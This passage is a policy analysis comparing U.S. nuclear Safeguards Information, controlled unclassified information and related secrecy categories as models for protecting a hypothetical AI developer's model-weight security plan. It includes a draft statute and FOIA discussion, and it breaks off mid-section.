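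Even if the order covered Larkfield's copy, classification would be a clumsy way to protect it. The Canadian who runs Larkfield's training systems could no longer read the plan's description of them, and Larkfield would need a facility clearance to keep the plan on its premises.

The rule about private information has one long-standing exception, which is also nuclear. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their explosive material is Restricted Data, which the government treats as secret from the moment it exists, no matter who thought of it. Obama's order leaves that category to the Act. SGI is a milder category because it is unclassified and nobody needs a clearance to read it, but the legal duty to protect it also covers private copies.

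### The test in section 147

Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act in 1980, and it appears in the U.S. Code as 42 U.S.C. 2167. It requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to prohibit the unauthorised disclosure of SGI by regulation or order. A map of every motion sensor along a power station's fence would be SGI if it met all of these conditions:

1. **It identifies a particular company's security.** The company must hold an NRC licence or be applying for one. A textbook on motion sensors doesn't qualify.
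2. **It is detailed.** A sentence in a brochure stating that the fence has sensors would fail here.
3. **It is about a protected subject.** These are the security measures for nuclear and other radioactive material in quantities that the NRC considers significant, the procedures for keeping track of the most sensitive material, and the security and location of equipment vital to a plant's safety.
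4. **Disclosure could do serious harm.** The NRC must reasonably expect a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on national defence and security.
5. **The harm would come through an attack.** Disclosure must significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count, however steep.

The classification order, which lets officials classify information because its disclosure would damage foreign relations, for example, has no equivalent to the fifth condition. The fifth condition ties SGI to a physical event that an engineer can reason about. If the sensors are visible from the public road, releasing a map of them adds little to the chance of a break-in.

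Section 147 covers private copies through the penalties, which apply to any person, "whether or not a licensee". Its phrase "by whomever possessed" describes nuclear material, not documents. Section 73.21 of the NRC's regulations explicitly places the general duty to protect SGI on anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" it, according to eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The plant that drew the map, the contractor that installed the sensors and the inspector who took a copy therefore all have to protect it. NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008) confirms that the duty continues after a person leaves the job.

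A person who breaks the rules can face a civil penalty, now more than $300,000 a day for each violation. A wilful violation is a felony that carries up to two years in prison, or up to twenty if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

Congress also limited what the NRC can keep secret. The NRC must apply the minimum restrictions needed, and whenever it makes a new SGI rule it must tell Congress what it wants to protect, why, and what alternatives it considered. It can't use the Act to keep the routes and quantities of nuclear waste shipments from the public, and section 147 doesn't authorize it to withhold anything from the responsible committees of Congress. Courts can review a decision that something is SGI, using the procedure for refused FOIA requests, in which the judge considers the matter afresh. Under a neighbouring section, the NRC can control the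 spread of information only where a law gives it that power.

Section 147 originally required the NRC to report to Congress every quarter on its use of the power, but that requirement lapsed in 2000. Obama's order forbids classifying information to conceal a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, but Section 147 has no similar rule. A plant manager who marked an embarrassing report as SGI would still be wrong if the report failed the five-part test, but the section doesn't address the manager's motive.

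### What a nuclear plant has to do

Section 73.22 of the eCFR, *Protection of Safeguards Information*, lists what a power station must protect, including the complete physical security plan, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, passwords, and the response force's size, weapons and arrival time. The plant must also protect inspection reports that reveal a weakness it hasn't corrected. After the plant corrects it, the NRC considers whether disclosure would expose other plants with similar systems. That rule is sensible for page 140 too, since Larkfield's competitors may have the same maintenance connection.

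One item on the list, the adversary characteristics document, comes from the government. It gives a fuller description of the attacker in the design basis threat. Because the document is SGI, the NRC can share it with a plant's security planners without requiring them to hold security clearances. The category therefore covers secrets the government shares with licensees as well as those licensees share with the government.

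To read SGI, a person must need it for a specific task, pass an FBI criminal records check based on fingerprints, and be judged trustworthy and reliable. That judgement usually rests on a background check covering at least employment, education and personal references. Some people are exempt from the checks because of their position, including certain federal, state and local officials and members of Congress who request SGI for oversight. The conditions for access don't mention citizenship.

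The people who create a document decide whether it is SGI. Someone authorised to make that decision puts their name, the date and a warning about penalties on the first page, and marks the top and bottom of every page. Anyone with access may make as many copies as the work requires, but only on a machine that doesn't let unauthorised people retrieve them. A document sent by post goes inside two sealed envelopes, with the SGI marking only on the inner one. The holder must destroy the document when nobody needs it any longer. Shredding is acceptable if the pieces are no more than a quarter of an inch wide and are mixed together.

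A document must lose its SGI status once it no longer meets the criteria. The NRC can remove the status or approve its removal, and someone else may remove it in consultation with whoever made the original decision. Whoever removes it must check that the released document wouldn't reveal protected information when combined with other material. Some information loses SGI status automatically. Shipment schedules under the full rules do so ten days after the last shipment in a series.

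Less dangerous facilities follow a lighter version called Safeguards Information—Modified Handling. Its rules, in section 73.23, now apply mainly to certain non-power reactors, such as research reactors. According to eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling*, the conditions for access are the same, but storage and computing are much easier:

| | Full SGI rules | Modified handling |
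|---|---|---|
| Who may read it | Someone who needs to know, has passed an FBI records check and is trustworthy | The same |
| Unattended paper | Locked security container | Locked drawer or cabinet |
| Computers | Stand-alone machine that nobody without SGI access can reach | Computer assigned to the facility, with a password or encryption on the files |
| Electronic transmission | NRC-approved secure device, or encrypted email prepared on a self-contained system | Protected circuit or encrypted file sent over a network |

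An AI regulator could borrow from the modified tier by setting stricter storage rules for plans whose loss would do more harm, while keeping the same test for who may read them.

### From emergency orders to a rule, 2001 to 2008

The NRC created the modified tier in a hurry, through orders it issued after the attacks of September 2001. These orders extended SGI duties to more information and to companies that had never had them. One order, in November 2003, covered certain firms that make or supply items containing radioactive material. The NRC could issue orders quickly, but they applied only to the companies they named. NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2005) therefore proposed turning them into general rules that would also bind future applicants.

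The NRC could require fingerprints from people seeking SGI at nuclear power plants, but not at the other facilities it now wanted to cover, so its 2005 proposal had to set different background checks for people who would read equally sensitive documents. Congress gave it that power in the Energy Policy Act that August, and the NRC (2006) published a revised proposal to reflect the new law and the public's comments. The final rule appeared in October 2008 and took effect the following February, more than seven years after the attacks.

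In one of the ten comment letters on the revised proposal, a state predicted that people would mark too many documents as SGI because they feared the penalties for marking too few. An AI regulator would face the same problem. The NRC had already accepted that people tend to "err on the safe side", and said it might make changes if this caused trouble, but it refused to remove the penalties. It also rejected a suggestion that participants in its hearings be allowed to label documents "may contain safeguards information" and leave the decision to staff, because that would encourage them to skip the analysis. The NRC was probably right about the label, but its answer did little to reduce the incentive to mark too much, since an employee risks prosecution for wrongly releasing an alarm layout but only wastes a colleague's time by marking a harmless document.

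In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to loosen the SGI rules for computers and telephones. People could discuss SGI over commercial systems that meet a federal encryption standard, without NRC approval of the equipment, and could view it from networked computers if the files stayed on a protected central system. The NRC said that it had historically expected people to treat SGI much like classified information, and that this no longer suited unclassified material or a design basis threat focused on non-state attackers. Using stand-alone computers had become a particular burden for companies designing new reactors.

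The proposal still appears to be pending. In late October, Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that a different measure was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order that prompted the proposal.

### A draft category for AI

Section 147 covers only nuclear facilities and materials, so it doesn't help Larkfield. The June 2026 executive order on AI doesn't fill the gap, because developers share their models under it voluntarily, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. If a licence required companies to submit security plans, a new law would be needed to protect those plans.

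Congress has adapted this model before. The next section of the Atomic Energy Act uses much of the same wording to protect unclassified information about the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programmes. A version for AI might read:

> (a) The regulator shall prohibit the unauthorised disclosure of information that specifically identifies a licensee's or applicant's detailed measures for protecting the weights of a covered model, uncorrected weaknesses in those measures, or the attackers that licensees must be able to stop. The prohibition applies only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm to public safety or national security by significantly increasing the likelihood that someone will steal, alter or sabotage the weights.
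>
> (b) The prohibition binds licensees, applicants and the regulator, their present and former staff and contractors, and anyone else who agrees in writing to protect the information.
>
> (c) The regulator shall apply the minimum restrictions needed. The prohibition does not cover information that is already lawfully public, or that a person produces without access to protected information.
>
> (d) Nobody may use this section to conceal a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Any person may give protected information to a member of Congress or an authorised committee, through a secure channel that Congress provides.
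>
> (e) Protection ends after two years unless the regulator finds that the information still meets the test in (a).

Paragraph (a) follows section 147 closely but adds "alter", because an intruder might tamper with a model instead of copying it. The list of people in (b) is narrower than the nuclear rule's "any person". The first sentence of (d) comes from Obama's classification order. The two-year limit is arbitrary, but some limit seems necessary when companies replace their systems so often.

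The network diagrams, alarm rules and list of jobs with access in Larkfield's plan qualify for protection because they identify one company's defences in detail and a thief could use them to reach the weights. Page 140 qualifies even more clearly because it describes an uncorrected weakness, the maintenance connection. After Larkfield closes that connection, this reason no longer applies, but the regulator should check whether the page still reveals something useful about Larkfield's other defences or a competitor's. The plan's introduction doesn't qualify because it says only that Larkfield takes security seriously and has a committee for it, so Larkfield should be able to show it to anyone.

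Many AI developers publish safety frameworks that explain which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will tighten security as models improve. Larkfield's framework promises that fewer than 100 people will have access to the weights of its newest model. The framework is already public, so the prohibition doesn't apply to it. If Larkfield then gave 300 people access and its lawyers tried to mark the new figure as protected, they would probably fail, because a number without names or job titles would help a thief very little. Paragraph (d) would also forbid the marking if its purpose was to hide a broken promise.

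A Larkfield engineer discovers that a chip found in most AI data centres can leak data from one customer's program to another's. The flaw isn't specific to Larkfield, so Larkfield may report it to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer may warn hospitals and banks that use the same chip. But a memo is protected if it states that Larkfield's second data centre has 40,000 of the chips and can't repair them before March. This distinction works as long as the warning leaves out where the engineer found the flaw. It would be harder to maintain if Larkfield were the chip's only large customer, because any public warning would then in effect describe Larkfield's weakness.

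**An outside academic's attack paper.** A professor works out how to recover part of a model's weights by sending carefully chosen questions to its public interface. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this in 2024 for one layer of some commercial models, and told the companies before publishing. The professor has never seen protected information, so she may publish, even if her paper makes theft easier. That changes if her co-author used to work at Larkfield and took the idea from page 140, since (b) binds former staff. It could be hard to tell which of them contributed what, and the risk of an investigation might discourage academics from working with former AI company employees.

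**An employee's complaint to Congress.** An engineer learns that Larkfield falsely told the regulator it had closed the maintenance connection. If she writes to her senator that Larkfield lied about a repair, without saying which one, she probably discloses nothing protected. But the senator's staff would struggle to investigate such a vague complaint, and (d) also lets her send page 140.

Her position under the nuclear rules would be less certain. Section 147 gives the NRC no authority to withhold SGI from congressional committees, but that limits only the agency. The 2008 rule describes the exemption from background checks as covering members of Congress who request SGI, and she would be sending it without a request. The regulations forbid anyone to disclose SGI except as they provide. An AI statute should say explicitly whether an employee may make such a disclosure, because someone with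 a genuine complaint shouldn't need a lawyer to find out whether making it is a felony.

### Does the nuclear model fit AI companies?

The case for copying SGI assumes that a leaked plan makes a disastrous theft significantly more likely. This seems true of Larkfield's plan, at least for thieves weaker than a major state. But applying section 147 also requires knowing which thefts would be disastrous, which is easier for the nuclear regulator. It can decide what needs protection by type and weight of material, and a kilogram of plutonium will be as dangerous next year as it is now. An AI regulator would have to use training compute or test results, which are weaker guides to danger. A model's weights also lose much of their value to a thief once he can freely download an equally capable model. The plan may still deserve protection then, because the same defences will guard the next model,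 but the regulator should have to show that they will.

#### Whether the handling rules match the attacker

The NRC's reason for relaxing its rules is a reason for an AI regulator to be cautious. SGI's locked containers and double envelopes are designed mainly to protect against terrorists and criminals. Larkfield has to worry about a foreign intelligence service, which would be more likely to compromise the computer on which the head of security reads the plan than to steal the plan from a cabinet. The networked viewing that the NRC proposes may be reasonable for a reactor designer's drawings, but it could therefore be a poor choice for page 140. An AI regulator would want the handling rules for its most sensitive documents to be closer to those for classified information, even if it kept SGI's easier conditions for access.

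Strict rules would be hard to follow, however, because AI companies change their systems constantly. A nuclear plant's fence can stay in the same place for decades, so the plant's security plan changes little, and only a few people consult it. Larkfield's engineers may change its network several times a day, and much of the information that would help an attacker is in configuration files and repair tickets. If the rules covered every such file, engineers would have to do their ordinary work on stand-alone computers, and slower repairs might make the company less secure.

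The regulator could apply the strict rules only to compiled documents, such as the plan, the list of known weaknesses and the inspection findings. This is consistent with the nuclear rules, which refer to the "composite" security plan. Similarly, Obama's order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Larkfield would protect its working files under its ordinary security obligations. An intruder who got into those files could still reconstruct much of the plan, but would have to find and assemble the pieces without attracting attention.

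#### Whether one company controls the site

A nuclear operator usually controls its own site, but an AI developer may rent computers from a cloud supplier in a building shared with the supplier's other customers. The "produces, receives, or acquires" wording partly addresses this problem, because if Larkfield gives its supplier a chapter of the plan, the supplier has to protect it. The AI draft would also bind the supplier, as a contractor.

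The supplier's own security documents are harder to classify. They describe how it protects both Larkfield's weights and a hospital's records, and the hospital has good reason to ask about them. If the regulator protected all of these documents, the supplier couldn't answer the hospital without breaking the law. If it protected none, a thief might learn most of what he needed from documents that the supplier shows to prospective customers. It would probably be best to let the supplier share general descriptions of the building, but protect any document that links a particular defence or weakness to a licensee's weights. That depends on the supplier keeping the two kinds of information apart, and many documents written for other purposes will contain both.

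A supplier might also serve two competing developers. If it repairs a weakness for Larkfield, it needs to be free to repair the same weakness for Larkfield's competitor without revealing where it first appeared. Section 147 has no special provision for this, and an AI regulator should write one.

#### Whether background checks can cover the staff

SGI is much more practical than classification for AI companies because it has no citizenship test. The Canadian who runs Larkfield's training systems could read the whole plan and the regulator's description of the attackers he has to stop, so his colleagues would no longer have to ask him for changes they couldn't explain. US export controls might still restrict him, since they can treat giving certain technical information to a foreign citizen as an export even when the person works in California.

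The checks are a weak defence against espionage. An FBI records search can reveal a US conviction but little about an engineer who arrived from abroad last year, and someone recruited by a foreign service would usually have a clean record. References and employment history help more, though an intelligence service can prepare those too. An AI regulator could require deeper checks for the few people who see the compiled list of weaknesses and accept ordinary ones for everyone else. It would need clear authority from Congress to require fingerprints. Without that authority, it could end up, as the NRC did, with different checks for people who read the same kind of document.

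#### How far the law can silence people

The free-speech premise is that the government may punish people for disclosing information the government didn't create. This is easiest to defend for Larkfield and its employees, who see the protected documents through a licensed activity and know about the duty in advance. It is weakest for the professor, who relies on her own research. The nuclear duty extends to anyone who "produces" SGI, and in 2008 the NRC told outside groups participating in its hearings that they must decide whether their own engineering analyses are SGI. Some of those groups would have had access to protected material, but the wording isn't limited to them.

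The Supreme Court has never decided whether section 147 can lawfully apply to someone like the professor. The closest dispute involved Restricted Data. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case some months later, after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The government would probably have a harder time defending secrecy for a paper about querying a chatbot than for an article about the hydrogen bomb.

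A journalist who receives page 140 from a Larkfield employee falls between the two. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because the call concerned a public issue and he had no part in recording it. The Court kept its ruling narrow, and a judge might see less public value in the exact location of an open connection than in the fact that Larkfield had lied about closing it.

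The draft avoids the problem by leaving the journalist out of (b), so the government could not stop her from printing page 140 in full. It could still prosecute the employee, unless the disclosure fell within (d). Extending the duty to everyone, as the nuclear rules do, would give the government some power over the journalist but very little over the reader it fears most, a foreign intelligence service, which a civil penalty would hardly deter.

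## Controlled unclassified information and other categories for industry security plans

Congress hasn't created a category like SGI for AI. If a federal agency received Larkfield's security plan now, its staff would probably mark it as controlled unclassified information (CUI), the government's general category for sensitive unclassified material that agencies have a legal or policy basis for protecting. CUI covers material as different as Social Security numbers and weaknesses in the electricity grid, and SGI is one of its many subdivisions. The marking would determine how officials handle their copy of the plan, but it would have very little effect on how Larkfield handles its own.

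### How the CUI system works

Federal agencies used to invent their own labels for sensitive documents, such as "for official use only". There were more than 100 of these markings, according to UC Santa Cruz's guide *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*. President Obama ordered a single system in 2010 through Executive Order 13556. The National Archives runs it, and the detailed 2016 rules are in 32 CFR Part 2002.

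Under eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), an official can mark a document as CUI only if it fits a category in the CUI Registry, a public list that the Archives maintains. Each category must rest on a law, regulation or government-wide policy. A law that exempts a kind of record from disclosure can qualify, but an agency head's general authority isn't enough. Larkfield's plan would probably fit the registry's category for confidential business information, since it is already a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets without authority.

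Most categories are CUI Basic, meaning the underlying law requires or permits agencies to protect the information but doesn't specify how. Agencies then apply a uniform set of controls. If the law sets its own controls, the information is CUI Specified. SGI is an example, because its rules require locked containers and fingerprint checks. Specified controls can be stricter than Basic ones or just different, and Basic controls apply wherever the law sets none.

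The Basic rules would be a poor fit for page 140, which describes Larkfield's open maintenance connection. They encourage agencies to share information with anyone who has a "lawful Government purpose", so an official elsewhere studying data centres might qualify. Someone can read SGI only if they need it for a specific task. The AI regulator could narrow the audience with one of the registry's approved limits, such as a list of named recipients, but it couldn't create its own. If Congress had given it the power to issue a regulation with stricter rules, it could do so and ask the Archives to list a new Specified category.

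### Which of Larkfield's documents are CUI?

Information a company keeps on its own systems is not CUI unless it came from an executive branch agency or was created or held for one. Two documents about the same open connection can therefore differ in whether they are CUI.

Larkfield's engineers wrote the original plan to defend Larkfield, so the copy on the company's servers isn't CUI. The regulator might argue that they wrote it for the government because the licence required it, but that argument seems weak. Under the rules, a company acts on an agency's behalf when it handles federal information and the handling isn't just incidental to selling the agency something. Larkfield would also need a plan even if it had no regulator.

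The copy that Larkfield files is CUI because the government now has it. The regulator's staff have to protect that copy, but filing it doesn't change the status of the one Larkfield kept. An employee who emailed the company's copy to a friend might breach her contract and violate trade secret law, but she wouldn't violate the CUI rules.

Suppose an inspector reads page 140 and replies that the connection is worse than Larkfield thinks, because it bypasses an alarm. The government created that comment, so it is CUI even on Larkfield's servers. If an engineer adds the inspector's point to the next version of page 140, the new page also contains CUI, because the rules cover paraphrases. After a few rounds of review, the plan would mix Larkfield's own sentences with the regulator's, and someone would have to keep track of which were which.

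The unclassified tearline about fake conference invitations also came from the government. It is CUI in Larkfield's files if the agency that sent it can identify a category for it in the registry.

CUI status still doesn't bind Larkfield automatically. Part 2002 applies directly only to executive branch agencies, and it applies to companies through agreements. If an agency has to share CUI and can't get an agreement, it must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protection, but Larkfield could ignore that encouragement. The rules count licences as agreements, so Larkfield's licence could require it to protect the inspector's comments and the tearline, and a separate condition could cover its own plan.

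But a licence condition wouldn't directly bind an engineer who left the licensee last year or a supplier that never signed anything, whereas the SGI rules bind anyone who acquires the information. Part 2002 also leaves penalties to other laws. A CUI marking doesn't by itself let an agency refuse a FOIA request.

### The contracting rule, 2025 to 2026

Part 2002 kept its basic design through 2025 and 2026, while the government worked on a contracting rule that would apply it to more companies. Defence contractors already had to protect CUI and report breaches. In January 2025 the council that writes federal procurement rules proposed similar duties for contractors to other agencies, and in June 2026 it published a revised version.

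Under the revision, the agency would list the CUI in each contract on a standard form, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). Contractors would have 72 hours to report an incident, up from eight in the first draft, and would no longer have to report suspected incidents. A contractor that found a document that looked like unmarked CUI would have to protect it until an official decided whether it was CUI. In October, Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that the rule was still pending and could arrive by the end of the year.

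The rule applies to companies that sell to the government, so it wouldn't cover Larkfield as a licensee. If Larkfield also had a federal contract, the duties would extend only to CUI under that contract. An AI regulator that wanted to apply the rule to its licensees would have to copy it into their licences. The provision on unmarked documents would be worth copying, since it would give Larkfield's engineers a safe way to treat a page of uncertain origin.

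### What a company holding CUI must do

A company that keeps CUI on its own computers normally has to follow Special Publication 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision has 110 requirements, which include limiting each person's access to what their job requires, using more than a password to identify people, keeping logs, repairing known faults and preparing for break-ins. The company must also write a security plan for the systems involved, so Larkfield would need a second plan to cover the systems that hold the regulator's comments on its first.

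The government has not settled on one edition of NIST SP 800-171. Part 2002 cites the 2015 original, the Defense Department enforces the second revision, and the proposed contracting rule would require the third.

When CUI concerns a critical programme or a high-value asset, an agency can add requirements from a companion publication, 800-172. NIST designed it to protect against the "advanced persistent threat", an attacker with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. The 2021 edition included requirements to have two people approve critical actions, search for intruders who have evaded detection, and staff a security centre around the clock. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) replaced that edition in May and has more on dividing up networks and checking suppliers. None of these requirements applies automatically,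 and NIST doesn't expect agencies to select them all.

For years, defence contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general examined a sample of them and found that they didn't consistently use the required controls, including strong passwords. That year the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' compliance. Level 1 covers basic protection for less sensitive contract information, and Level 2 follows 800-171. Level 3, which government assessors check, adds 24 requirements from the 2021 edition of 800-172.

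A final rule made CMMC part of defence contracting in September 2025. Its toughest requirement for ordinary contractors was that, from 10 November 2026, many companies at Level 2 would need a certificate from an independent assessor. The Pentagon suspended that requirement in July 2026 because its research suggested that many businesses would leave the defence industry (SC Media, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026). Self-assessments continue (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). By September, the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). In late October, a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

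This is weak evidence against independent checks of AI companies. CMMC covers tens of thousands of contractors, many of them small, while SAFE-AI's highest tier might contain a dozen companies that spend billions of dollars on computers. The 2019 audit seems more relevant because it suggests that companies will overstate their security when nobody checks. Contractors that overstate theirs can face penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money. A licensee isn't asking for money, so an AI regulator would need its own penalties for careless self-assessments, though deliberately lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

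### Would these controls stop the thieves who want model weights?

RAND's 2024 study of model weight theft sorted attackers into five levels. The lowest level is amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000, and the highest is a leading state's highest-priority operations, with perhaps 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. NIST's 800-171 should help a good deal against the lower levels, such as a criminal who has bought an employee's password. It helps much less against a foreign service that knows of a software fault nobody else has found, or that has recruited someone with legitimate access.

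The enhanced requirements come closer. If Larkfield required two people to approve any large transfer from its storage system, the engineer in the FBI's warning couldn't copy the weights alone. But the requirements don't resolve RAND's doubt that AI companies could defend themselves against the top level of attacker without government help.

Both publications also protect only systems that hold CUI, and Larkfield's weights aren't CUI, because the company made them for itself. Larkfield could meet all 110 requirements on the machine that stores the inspector's comments and leave its training cluster unchanged. Its CMMC certificate would then be accurate but wouldn't cover the weights. The regulator could fix this by writing selected requirements into the licence and applying them explicitly to the weights. It should include some from 800-172, since 800-171 aims to keep information secret,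 not to prevent tampering.

800-171 is a reasonable minimum for protecting the documents themselves, but foreign intelligence services target contractors' unclassified files. In 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a US Navy contractor's unclassified network. Officials said the material was highly sensitive when combined, which is also true of the material in a security plan. The theft is weaker evidence of whether the controls work than of what attackers want, because it isn't public whether the contractor met 800-171 at the time.

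### Categories that Congress created for other industries

Several industries have their own statutes for security information, and all the resulting categories are now part of CUI. Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) is information about weaknesses in vital systems that companies choose to give the Department of Homeland Security. Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) includes the security plans of high-risk chemical plants. Sensitive Security Information (SSI) covers transport, mainly airports, airlines and ports. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission administers Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), which covers details of the energy system that would help someone attack it.

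| Category | Statute | Is submission voluntary? | Who must protect it | May the regulator use it for enforcement? | Penalty for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGI (nuclear) | Atomic Energy Act, section 147 | No | Anyone who produces, receives or acquires it | Yes | Civil penalty of more than $300,000 a day; up to 2 years in prison, or 20 for intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country |
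| PCII (critical infrastructure) | Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Yes | Officials, and others who get it from the government | Not in a civil case without the company's written consent; criminal investigators may use it | For federal employees, up to a year in prison and dismissal |
| CVI (chemicals) | Chemical security Act of 2014, which expired in July 2023 | No | Chemical plants, officials and others who receive it | Yes, in proceedings that treat it like classified information | Civil penalty; discipline for federal employees |
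| SSI (transport) | 49 U.S.C. 114(r) and 40119 | Mostly no | Transport companies, officials, contractors and others who receive it | Yes | Civil penalty; discipline for federal employees |
| CEII (energy) | Federal Power Act, section 215A | Mostly no | Commission and Energy Department staff, and outsiders who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Discipline for staff; loss of access and possible sanctions for outsiders |

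PCII couldn't protect a licensee's plan, because the 2002 Act doesn't treat information as voluntary if a company submits it as a basis for a licensing decision. Larkfield could use the Act for something it didn't have to report, such as an account of why the phishing attack reached a laptop. Homeland Security couldn't then use that account in a civil case against Larkfield. This would fill part of the gap that the 2015 information-sharing Act leaves, but only if the account reached Homeland Security and not just a Commerce Department office.

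PCII protection is also sensibly limited, because the government may still act on a fact that it learns in some other way. If Larkfield volunteers that the maintenance connection is open, and an inspector later finds it, the regulator can rely on the inspector's finding. Without that rule, a company could protect itself from penalties by disclosing its weaknesses just before an inspection.

SSI is the closest match to SGI, and it improves on SGI because the transport statute, like Obama's classification order, forbids officials to use the label to hide violations or avoid embarrassment. Its weakness is that an agency can decide after a disclosure that the information was SSI, as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did in the case of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal. In 2003, during an alert about hijackings, the TSA told marshals by unmarked text message that it was cancelling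 overnight missions. MacLean told a reporter, and the agency dropped the plan after an outcry. It fired him in 2006 and decided the same year that the message had been SSI. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that federal whistleblower law could still protect him, because the ban on disclosure came from the agency's regulations, not the statute.

Much like the transport statute, the draft AI category in the previous section requires the regulator to prohibit disclosure, so one of the regulator's employees might be able to rely on MacLean's case. The law in that case doesn't cover Larkfield's staff, because they work for a private company. Under the draft, they could rely only on paragraph (d), which covers disclosures to Congress.

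CEII has two features that the other categories mostly lack. A designation lasts at most five years unless the commission renews it, and an outsider with a good reason can read some of the material after signing a non-disclosure agreement. An AI regulator could let academics study old inspection findings this way, with the companies' names removed. Sharing page 140 this way while the connection was still open would be reckless.

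When the chemical programme expired in July 2023, companies had been filing security plans for about sixteen years, and many of the plants they described were still operating with the same fences. The lapse in the regulator's authority made it doubtful whether it could still punish a leak. An AI statute should keep the secrecy duties in force even if Congress lets the licensing scheme end.

The draft AI category already has SGI's reach over companies' own copies, a ban on hiding violations and a time limit. It lacks anything like PCII, and a sixth paragraph could supply it:

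> (f) The regulator may not use a voluntary report as evidence in a civil case against the company that made it. It may use the same facts if it obtains them independently. The duties in this section continue if the licensing scheme ends.

### What auditors found about markings

A good statute won't prevent people from marking the wrong documents. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that TSA lacked adequate guidance on what counted as SSI and had no proper system for checking its staff's decisions. TSA later improved its procedures, but the disputes continued. In January 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published an audit of computer security at New York's Kennedy airport with passages blacked out because TSA had marked them as SSI over his objections. He said the passages described generic weaknesses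 and that earlier reports had disclosed similar ones without complaint from TSA.

An AI regulator would often face this problem because its staff would be judging descriptions of computer weaknesses. "Some machines lack current updates" is true of almost every large organisation, so it reveals little, but naming the machines would make the statement sensitive. In the Kennedy airport case, the agency also had an interest in the result because the audit covered its own systems.

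Missing and inconsistent markings have been more of a problem for general CUI. In 2023 the Defense Department's inspector general found that parts of the department hadn't made sure that documents carried the required markings or that staff completed their training. Contractors are still complaining. One industry source told Starks that many contractors don't know exactly what CUI is, despite their best efforts. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, has asked for objective signs that a document is probably unmarked CUI. Contractors have an interest in lighter rules, but the inspector general's findings support their complaints.

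These audits examined procedures and paperwork, so they don't show how often a wrong marking exposed a secret or kept a useful warning from someone who needed it. Missing markings are probably the more dangerous error for Larkfield's compiled plan. Excessive markings are probably worse for the regulator's warnings, because a warning is useless if the Canadian who runs the training systems can't see it.

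The CUI rules are written to discourage both errors. They count it as misuse to mark a document that doesn't qualify, and they require each agency to let holders challenge a marking. An official who has significant doubt about whether to add an extra limit on sharing is supposed to leave it off. But a challenge takes effort, and an engineer who receives an over-marked warning may never learn that a colleague could have read it. The AI regulator could have someone outside the inspection team check a random sample of markings every quarter, and it could publish how many were wrong in each direction.

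## Whether the public could obtain a security plan under freedom-of-information law

A reporter who hears that Larkfield has left a connection into one of its data centres open can ask the regulator for the company's security plan. To refuse, the regulator would need one of FOIA's nine exemptions, because the CUI marking on the plan's cover isn't sufficient grounds. Under current law, it could probably withhold most of the plan. But the exemption that fits best is meant for business secrets, so it protects the regulator's own inspection findings less reliably, and those could be just as useful to a thief.

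An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request. It must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so it can't withhold a whole security plan just because one page is exempt. If the requester sues, the agency has to prove to a judge that the exemption applies.

### When the plan becomes an agency record

In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. A publisher won access to court decisions in the Justice Department's files even though judges had written them. So a security plan can be an agency record even though Larkfield's engineers wrote it. To decide whether an agency controls a document, courts look mainly at whether officials can use it as they like, have relied on it and have filed it with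 their own papers. A plan that the regulator had reviewed and approved would meet that test, even if Larkfield had stamped every page as its property.

A document doesn't become an agency record just because the agency has a right to demand it. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors sought the raw data from a diabetes study that the government had paid for. The government had the right to obtain the data but never did, and the Court ruled that FOIA didn't apply. If inspectors read page 140 at Larkfield's office and left it there, FOIA probably wouldn't cover the page, but it would cover any notes they took back to the regulator.

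### Exemption 4: confidential business information

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from someone outside the government. From 1974, courts usually treated information as confidential only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position.

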